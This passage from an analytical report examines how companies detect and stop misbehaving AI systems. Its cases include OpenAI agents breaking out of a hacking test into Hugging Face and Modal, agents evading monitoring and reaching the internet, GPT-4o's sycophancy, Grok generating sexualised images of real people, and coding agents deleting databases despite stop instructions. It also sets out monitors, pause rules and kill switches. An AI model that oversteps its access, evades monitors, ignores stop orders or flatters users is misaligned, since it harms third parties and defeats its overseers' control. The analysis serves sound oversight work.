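Its earliest account, published on 21 July, was even more favourable. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the post did not mention the warnings in May, June or early July. OpenAI may not have connected them yet. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened, according to Fortune (2026).

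Reuters reported that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies", but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The technical report later confirmed the main point, that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until 20 July. Reuters' sources dated the companies' first communication to around 20 July, but OpenAI says in the report that it made its customer enquiry on 17 July.

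Reuters estimated that at least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI realising there was a problem. By OpenAI's own dates, the gap was about 55 days. One source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, but Reuters could not establish whether this was related to the attack.

Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation asked Reuters whether OpenAI had left the agent unattended or had not known how to contain it. Staff investigated and could have advised a stop, but decided on 27 June that it was unnecessary, so neither description fits. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities and motives of AI agents, argued that companies in a race will not invest enough in security without government oversight. Marcus called for OpenAI's management to be replaced.

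Hindsight makes such decisions look worse than they were. Disaster investigators look for the warnings that preceded the disaster, but rarely count similar warnings that were not followed by harm. Suppose OpenAI's staff had seen 50 similar cases that spring and 49 had been harmless. The one in May would not have stood out, and stopping work for each of them would have been expensive.

Outsiders do not know how often similar incidents occurred. According to The Decoder, the AI evaluation organisation METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data to find out. A count would make it easier to judge what OpenAI's staff should have concluded.

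The decision in May is easier to excuse than the later ones, because the team had seen rule-breaking but, as far as anyone outside knows, no damage. On 27 June, the on-call staff had confirmed that agents were using the server to move around the network, and stopping the test would have caused little disruption. Letting it continue was a poor decision even given what they knew at the time. The restart on 7 July was riskier, because responders had by then found that the agents could take control of a server. However, the leaders did not have all the information their colleagues had.

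It is also uncertain whether an earlier stop would have prevented the break-in. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement, which mentions only an earlier response. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, repaired the server and restarted two days later, the agents might have found another way out, as they did in July. The 46 days would have helped only if OpenAI had used some of them to find out why the agents were misbehaving.

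### What the independent investigation covered

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work, so much that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

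The investigators studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, and their findings include little about the decisions OpenAI's staff made. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned changes. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims.

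The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they considered how their report might affect companies' willingness to invite investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

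The public account of who knew what therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, with some details from reporters' unnamed sources. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly those instructions set limits. A fuller investigation would need the staff's messages from 27 June and 5 July, and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

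### Severity triggers and the rule to pause

OpenAI is changing how staff escalate such warnings. It is introducing severity triggers, which specify the behaviour staff must report and the response each kind requires. Examples include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without permission and bypassing another company's security. The behaviour the team saw in May would have met at least two of these triggers. OpenAI is also setting thresholds that determine whether it must contain a problem in a training run immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one.

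A trigger lets staff act before they have worked out the cause. With a trigger for refunds larger than the price of the damaged item, the retailer's responder could have escalated the case without first considering a product recall.

OpenAI also plans to define decision rights for these incidents, covering who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, contain the damage, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It does not say which people or roles will hold these rights. The right to approve a restart could have made a particular difference on 7 July, if the person responsible had also had to ask what the agents had been trying to do.

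The default-to-pause rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false. It applies to the most severe alerts from the monitoring of models' reasoning, such as one about a breach of a critical security boundary. Staff must be available to answer these alerts at any hour, and they can end the experiment immediately. The company is also building a system to end an experiment automatically if nobody answers. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human action.

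On 27 June, the on-call staff judged whether the situation was serious enough to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to let it continue, which they could not have done because they had confirmed the activity themselves. However, someone could still call an alert false because hacking is normal in a hacking test. To prevent this, the severity triggers need to state that an attack outside the assigned target always counts as a real alert.

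On 19 July, the rule could have saved hours. If OpenAI had paged staff within 30 minutes of the alert at 12:03 and they had paused the tests 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, 100 minutes before they began to read the stored secrets. But the alert came from a cybersecurity tool and concerned unusual use of access rights, and OpenAI might not have classed it as most severe. Staff would also have needed to know which tests to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or test, which should shorten that search.

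The rule would have made less difference on the other dates. In May, a team noticed the behaviour without an alert, so nothing would have started the 30 minutes. OpenAI says its new procedure will also cover problems that employees notice themselves. In early July, staff did take the server offline, and the mistake was to resume the tests too soon.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the break-in?

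OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some wrote that it was unauthorised or unethical.

But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and it says it used what it had learned to make them better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. Good results on that incident are therefore weaker evidence than good results on a new one would be.

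OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised. Wijk and colleagues write that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% could have produced hundreds of false alarms. Staff could still have found the real alerts, especially as hundreds of agents were misbehaving, but might have taken longer to decide which alerts to trust.

If the page had come a full day before the breach, the new 30-minute rule would have left staff at least 23 hours to carry out the pause, which was enough time to stop the breach. But staff had already investigated a real alert on 27 June and decided not to stop the test. The monitoring would have prevented the breach only if they had also followed the new rule.

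The claim also covers only Hugging Face. At 08:30 UTC on 9 July, about 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach, agents gained control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, another company's service. OpenAI does not say when its monitor would have paged staff. If it had paged them 30 hours before the breach, that would fit OpenAI's claim and could have protected Hugging Face, but it would have been about 14 hours too late for Modal's customer.

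## When managers must withdraw a product

Few people outside OpenAI would have noticed if it had stopped the hacking test in June. When a company withdraws a product, though, it publicly loses revenue and its customers lose something they rely on. Harm from the product may be spread across so many users that each case looks minor or has another explanation.

In the pause rule, c rises with every customer and h becomes harder to estimate. Managers can see lost sales on a screen within hours, but they learn about harm through anecdotes, complaints and uneasy staff.

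### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and by Friday everyone had it. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

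OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, explained how that happened. As part of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards responses that score well. The update's changes included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

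The second account also disclosed, unlike the first, that some experienced staff had said this version felt slightly off. Before each launch, these staff talk to the new model and judge how it behaves, which they call a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests.

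The other evidence favoured a launch. The update did well in automated tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, in which a small share of users try a new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so none of these results measured what worried the testers. The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and a model that flattered users would easily do well in a test of whether they liked it. OpenAI launched the update and later called the decision "the wrong call".

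Staff spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. This removed much of the misbehaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

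The rollback returned users to the March version, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to an update that was live for less than a week, but they are a reason to doubt that the rollback ended the harm.

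OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI says that someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, but doesn't specify who.

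### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in 2025 also owned the social network X. Grok has an account on X and replies to users in public. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users began asking it to undress women and children, and Grok publicly posted the results.

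Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. From the spring of 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views.

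Requests jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Indicator reports that on the same day Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, counted roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute among the images it monitored. On 5 January the non-profit AI Forensics published an analysis of 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year. Bouchaud found in *Grok Unleashed* that 53% of them contained people in minimal attire.

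X first warned its users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot. Grok's media tab also disappeared, according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, but Grok continued to make the images.

On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. According to DW, X said this was to prevent anonymous abuse, while critics accused it of charging for an abusive practice. On 14 January X stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in bikinis and similar clothing, a restriction that also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also blocked users from generating such images from scratch, but only where they are illegal.

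The evidence is less clear for Grok's separate app and website. On 22 January, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that both still let users make sexual content in private. But the British online safety regulator Ofcom stated in October that in January the company, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked images of real people in revealing attire on the separate service. Both accounts could be true if the block covered only some countries, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make such images in the app. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised images after users told it that the subject had not consented.

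Regulators acted within days. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok and later opened its own investigation. Both of X's restrictions followed Ofcom's first contact, so outside pressure may have hastened them. Formal rulings take far longer. Ofcom was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law, and the Commission's decision was still pending in December (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

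### Counting the images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, each estimated how many images Grok made before the first restriction. For the Times, Conger and colleagues found from an analytics company's data that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of these images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

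The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days up to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, including 101 of children, and scaled these numbers up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in that time. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting total as about three million. The figure for children is:

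101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. The CCDH's total is higher than the Times figure partly because it covers men and children as well as women. It also includes anyone shown in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH did not examine prompts, original photographs or consent, so some of the three million images may show the people who requested them.

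On the lower estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had switched off image editing on 5 January, when Ofcom made contact, it could have prevented about 600,000 of these images by 8 January.

X said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok, that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if hostile prompts lead to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". His statement about naked images may be accurate, because Grok usually refused to produce nudes, but most of the complaints concerned people in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. Users got these images by asking for them in plain words, so "bug" does not describe the problem well, and the company took two weeks to block the requests on X.

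### Where each company lost time

| Interval | GPT-4o update | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Testers uneasy before launch; users complained at once | Staff warned managers months earlier; the images were public |
| Judging | About two days, to Sunday 27 April | Needed little more than a look at Grok's account |
| Deciding | Hours, on the Sunday | Up to eight days for the first limit, six more for the block |
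| Stopping | New prompt that night, rollback by about Tuesday | In stages, with the app and website covered only in part |

After the launch, OpenAI took two days to judge whether the complaints reflected a real fault. Once staff were sure, they acted the same day. A test for sycophancy would have shortened the delay and would probably have prevented the launch.

Better tests would have made little difference at X and xAI. Blocking a type of request was technically possible, since X did it on 14 January, so the delay was probably time managers spent deciding. This is an inference, because neither company has said when its managers first discussed a restriction.

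### Why managers hesitate

Both products did well on the measures their managers watched. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the share of users who returned daily or weekly as an important measure. At xAI, Siddiqui and colleagues report, Musk championed "user active seconds", the time people spend conversing with Grok. Flattery can raise the share of users who return, and sexual content can raise the time they spend. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history but did not mention the images. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December.

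Rivals add to the pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. The company had by then replaced GPT-4o with a safer model, which Turley said was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Grok also had a strong rival in ChatGPT, which had long ranked dozens of places above it in the app stores.

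Launch dates matter too. When two OpenAI employees raised worries about monitoring, executives reportedly pointed to the release schedule. An update usually combines many improvements, so holding it back over one doubt delays them all. People who raise a doubt also need stronger evidence than people who want to launch. In early 2025, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small, and nothing happened for months.

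Staff also need to know who can order a withdrawal. X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. For most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, though Herald Business puts it at about six late in the year. In early December, the month the editing tools reached X, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU mentions Grok, and managers are unlikely to put anyone in charge of a risk the company has not listed.

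Ashley St. Clair, a writer who was the subject of some of the images and is in a custody dispute with Musk, says that Musk could have stopped the abuse single-handedly. If she is right, the person with the authority to stop it was also the one pushing hardest for more use. Someone whose success doesn't depend on usage figures also needs the authority to withdraw a product.

### When withdrawal does harm

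A quick withdrawal can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored the old model for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had built their working methods around GPT-4o. One of them called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had used it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist.

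Researchers disagree about why users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* presents the professional users' protest as a rational response to losing a carefully tuned tool. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) leans towards explaining the protest as grief over a broken attachment, and cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Protests are a poor guide to whether a withdrawal was right, because the users most attached to a harmful product may most need protection from it.

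The August case is also weak evidence about emergencies. People had used GPT-4o for over a year, but they had used the sycophantic update for only a few days and had little time to build anything around it. Withdrawing a product becomes more disruptive as customers adapt to it, which is a reason to act in the first days.

If a product is old and the danger is not urgent, a company can give notice before withdrawing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users discussed not only the loss itself but also notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether a replacement was ready. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it announced the date two weeks ahead and left the model available to software developers (OpenAI, 2026).

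The other objection is that many alarms prove minor. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and testers may well have felt uneasy about some that turned out harmless, though the company has not published a count. But acting on a doubt before launch does little harm, because customers lose nothing they already have. Even if only one such doubt in five is justified, a week's delay is worthwhile when a bad launch would do more than five times as much harm as the delay. The objection is even weaker in the case of restricting Grok, since anyone could check that alarm by looking at Grok's posts.

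### Partial measures and staged release

Managers can often take steps short of withdrawing a product, such as changing its system prompt. OpenAI's prompt change took effect within hours, while the rollback took a day. A prompt change may not fix the whole problem, but it reduces the harm while staff prepare a better fix.

X could have switched off the editing of photographs of people and kept the rest of Grok running. Instead, its early measures only changed who could use the function or where the results appeared. Limiting it to paying users sharply cut the number of images, but for another six days those users could still undress strangers in photographs. People who lose a function in one place may look for it in another, so a partial withdrawal has to cover the app and the website as well as the social network.

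A staged release limits harm because a company gives a new version to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's April update reached everyone about a day after the rollout began. If OpenAI had stopped at a tenth of its 500 million weekly users and waited over the weekend, the update would have reached about 50 million people, and the company would probably still have heard the complaints.

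Small stages can miss rare harm. If a fault seriously harms each user with probability q, the chance that at least one of n users comes to harm is:

1 − e^(−nq)

Suppose a product harms one in every 100,000 users. A trial with 20,000 users has an 18% chance of producing at least one case, and a trial with 200,000 has an 86% chance. A release to 500 million would harm about 5,000 people. Staff must also recognise a case when it occurs, and some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, take longer to develop than most trials last.

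The trial also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and its results were misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. If the retailer tried a more generous refund agent on 5% of its customers and measured only their satisfaction, the overpayments would look like an improvement. The retailer would need to compare each refund with the price of the damaged item, and keep the old agent running for the other 95% so that it could quickly move everyone back.

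## Making the stop work

Once the retailer's responder had permission to pause the refund agent, doing so took ten minutes. The retailer had only one agent, and the responder knew where it ran. A company with thousands of agents may have no complete list of them, and an order to stop may reach some of them late or not at all.

### From the order to a safe stop

Staff have to find every running copy of the system. The retailer's agent might serve customers on the website and in the phone app, and an engineer might have forgotten a third copy that is running on a test server and can still make real payments. OpenAI's staff missed one version when they shut down a family of research models in July 2026. A search takes time in an emergency, so it is better to keep a register of copies and refuse to run any that aren't on it.

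Responders also have to block new work. Many systems automatically restart a program that has ended, which helps after a crash but undoes a deliberate stop. If the responder shuts down the refund agent without closing the complaint queue, a new copy may pick up the next complaint.

A program may also take a while to end. OpenShift, a platform for running software, sends a job's main process a request to finish, waits, and then ends it by force. OpenShift's *Handling Job Timeouts and Interruptions* treats passing the request on to any other processes as a separate matter. Amazon's cloud service gives a training job 120 seconds to save its results, according to AWS's *StoppingCondition*. That is sensible for a job that only computes, but an agent that is deleting records could do a lot of damage in two minutes.

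Cancelling an agent's credentials contains any copy that staff have missed. It works badly if the agent shares an employee's access, because it locks out the employee too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access in December 2025 and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. If each agent has its own credentials, staff can cancel one agent's access without affecting anyone else.

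Agents can start other agents or jobs, which may keep running after the first agent stops. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases in which work started by an agent ran unmonitored, and that the company plans to end such work automatically.

Finally, staff have to leave connected systems in a safe state, which European law requires for high-risk AI. If they stop the refund agent after it has told the bank to pay a customer but before it has recorded the payment, a clerk who takes over may pay the customer again. Stopping a system also cannot undo some of its effects. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not bring back those already on the road.

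Other organisations may control some of the connected systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation can stop everything by itself only in the first case. In the other two, its stop plan should list whom to call and what that person can switch off.

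Organisations should be able to stop an agent without relying on its cooperation. When an agent built on the software OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox, an alignment director at Meta repeatedly told it to stop from a phone. It continued until the director got to a computer and ended the program directly. By then, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent. Users should also check from outside the conversation that the agent has stopped. At the retailer, that means watching the payment system until no new refunds appear.

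### The incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the internet, although it should have been working offline. Its task was to find information about a person from a set of clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it connected to a public chatbot and, after a successful test, sent 18 more questions.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. OpenAI writes in its incident report that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet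 curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

| Interval | Minutes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour to the alert | Up to 15 | 9% |
| From the alert to acknowledgement | 3 | 2% |
| From acknowledgement to the manual stop | About 150 | 89% |
| Total | About 168 | 100% |

If the alert came in less than 15 minutes, the last interval's share was even larger, up to 98%. Better detection could therefore have saved at most 15 minutes. Someone was on duty that Sunday and responded at once, so a staff shortage does not explain the delay either.

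The failed automatic stop probably caused much of it. A responder who expects dangerous runs to stop by themselves may assume that a run that continues is safe. OpenAI's sentence does not make clear whether the mechanism broke or nobody had set it up for that kind of alert, and the responders may not have known either. The alert could have prevented the confusion by showing whether an automatic stop was due and whether it had happened. Staff would also have needed a standing instruction to stop the run by hand if the automatic stop had failed.

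If the default-to-pause rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes, or by about 45 minutes after the behaviour began. The run continued for about two hours past that deadline.

OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and the agent's questions seem to have done little damage. But a similar delay could do more damage in another incident. On 19 July, agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets 160 minutes after the alert. In September, 153 minutes passed between the alert and the stop. With the same delay in July, staff would have stopped the agents only seven minutes before they began reading the secrets.

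A fully automatic stop would remove the time spent judging and deciding, but it would also act on false alarms. The monitor in the earlier example raises 90 real alerts and 999 false ones a day, so ending every flagged run would destroy 999 harmless runs to catch 90 harmful ones. Pausing the flagged runs would do less damage because the harmless ones could resume. OpenAI has described a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user to examine it.

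### The pause and the 35-second halt

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further. The company also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

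During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on 1 October with better monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

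The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year had also found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

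On 9 November the company introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job requests a unique number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
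3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions, so that it does not have to check every request with Control Room. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

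This works without relying on the job to stop itself. Researchers write and change their own jobs all the time, so a stop function inside each job would be hard to keep reliable. But every job has to go through the same few pieces of software to get output from a model. The register of job numbers also makes it easier to find what is running.

If Control Room fails, no job can get output from a model. This prevents a repeat of September's problem, in which a safeguard failed and the run carried on, but it makes research depend on Control Room. If Control Room were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, the research that relies on it would stop for nearly nine hours in total.

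The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the intervention time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that they are counted from when Control Room receives the order. If staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged September's alert, the intervention would have taken under 19 minutes instead of 168. If they had still spent two and a half hours in doubt, Control Room would have made little difference.

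CIOL notes that the underlying process may keep running after a stop cuts off its access to the model. A script that an agent has already started could go on deleting files, so staff may still have to end the process and cancel its credentials. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the 35-second figure, or said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

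### Damage done before anyone can react

In July 2025 a company founder using an AI coding agent from Replit put a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. The agent deleted the founder's company's live database anyway, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 took nine seconds. The coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, with a credential that the company had obtained for managing web addresses. Nobody had noticed that the credential could also be used to delete live data. A halt that took 35 seconds, as OpenAI's did, would have come 26 seconds too late, even if someone had ordered it the moment the deletion began.

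A simple model shows when stopping can help. Let a be the time an action takes to do all its damage, L the total loss, and T the intervention time. If the damage builds up steadily, then:

loss before the stop = L × T/a, if T is less than a

loss before the stop = L, if T is equal to or greater than a

If an agent needs an hour to delete 10,000 files and staff stop it after 15 minutes, a quarter of the files are gone. To save half of PocketOS's data, someone would have had to stop the agent within four and a half seconds.

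When the action finishes first, the outcome depends on whether staff can undo it.

| | Staff can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes longer than the intervention | Watch and stop it | Watch closely and stop it early |
| Finishes before people can intervene | Review it afterwards and reverse it | Require approval beforehand |

A person therefore needs to approve an action in advance if it cannot be undone and would finish before anyone could stop it. At the retailer, that applies to sending out customers' records but not to changing a price. Slow actions can also need approval if even the first small part of the damage would be unacceptable.

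The retailer should use a pessimistic figure for T, because a stop that takes ten minutes on a weekday afternoon may take hours on a Sunday morning. Even an action that takes an hour can then finish before the people on duty can stop it.

Approval also has a cost. Let q be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, m the share of harmful actions that reviewers reject, and w the cost of one review, including delays and harmless actions that reviewers turn down by mistake. Approval is worthwhile when:

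q × m × L > w

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers using the best screen rejected about 76% of harmful requests. At that rate, if a review costs £2, checking £50 refunds is worthwhile only if more than about one in 19 is wrong. If a mistaken deletion would cost £100,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above about one in 38,000. Managers can therefore require approval for rare, destructive actions without asking staff to approve hundreds of small ones.

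OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the company's monitoring does not pause each action while checking it, and can miss problems. OpenAI therefore similarly recommends that developers have a human approve consequential actions.

The system that carries out the action has to enforce the approval. In the retailer's case, the database should refuse any deletion without a supervisor's approval, whatever the agent has been told. The approver must also be someone other than the person whose access the agent uses. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's access and made its change without a second person's approval.

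A firm can sometimes delay an action instead of requiring approval for it. If the database waits 24 hours before carrying out a deletion, staff have a day to notice and cancel it. But this also delays legitimate deletions, which could be a problem when a customer has a legal right to have data removed quickly.

### How often do stops fail?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* has the best collection of cases so far, with 695 incidents sorted into 12 types of failure. In 60 of them (8.6%), people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42 (6.0%), someone tried to stop the system or hand the task to a person, and the attempt failed. An incident can belong to several types, so some may be counted in both groups.

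The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged as involving agents, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 records. They read the news reports behind each one and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent or had not caused a real failure.

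The paper defines an agent broadly, including companion chatbots and a phone feature that summarises news alerts. Of the 42 failed interventions, 25 involved systems with little autonomy, such as the chatbot Replika, which continued making sexual advances after users objected. The other 17 involved systems acting largely by themselves. By contrast, 54 of the 60 incidents without a timely chance to intervene involved high autonomy. The paper draws no conclusions from such differences in numbers, because they may reflect which incidents people reported.

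The percentages are not rates for all deployments, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many stops succeeded. Forty-two failures would be 84% of 50 attempts but less than 0.1% of 50,000. A stop that works within a minute rarely makes the news, so the databases probably undercount successes. They also lack many failures that companies have kept private.

The search also missed some published cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 in total. None of the 23 required adding a new type of failure to the list, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

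A company could calculate a real failure rate from its own records. If it logged 400 orders to stop an agent and eight failed, the rate would be 2%. It would need to log successful stops as carefully as failed ones.

### Time limits, caps, linked shutdown and drills

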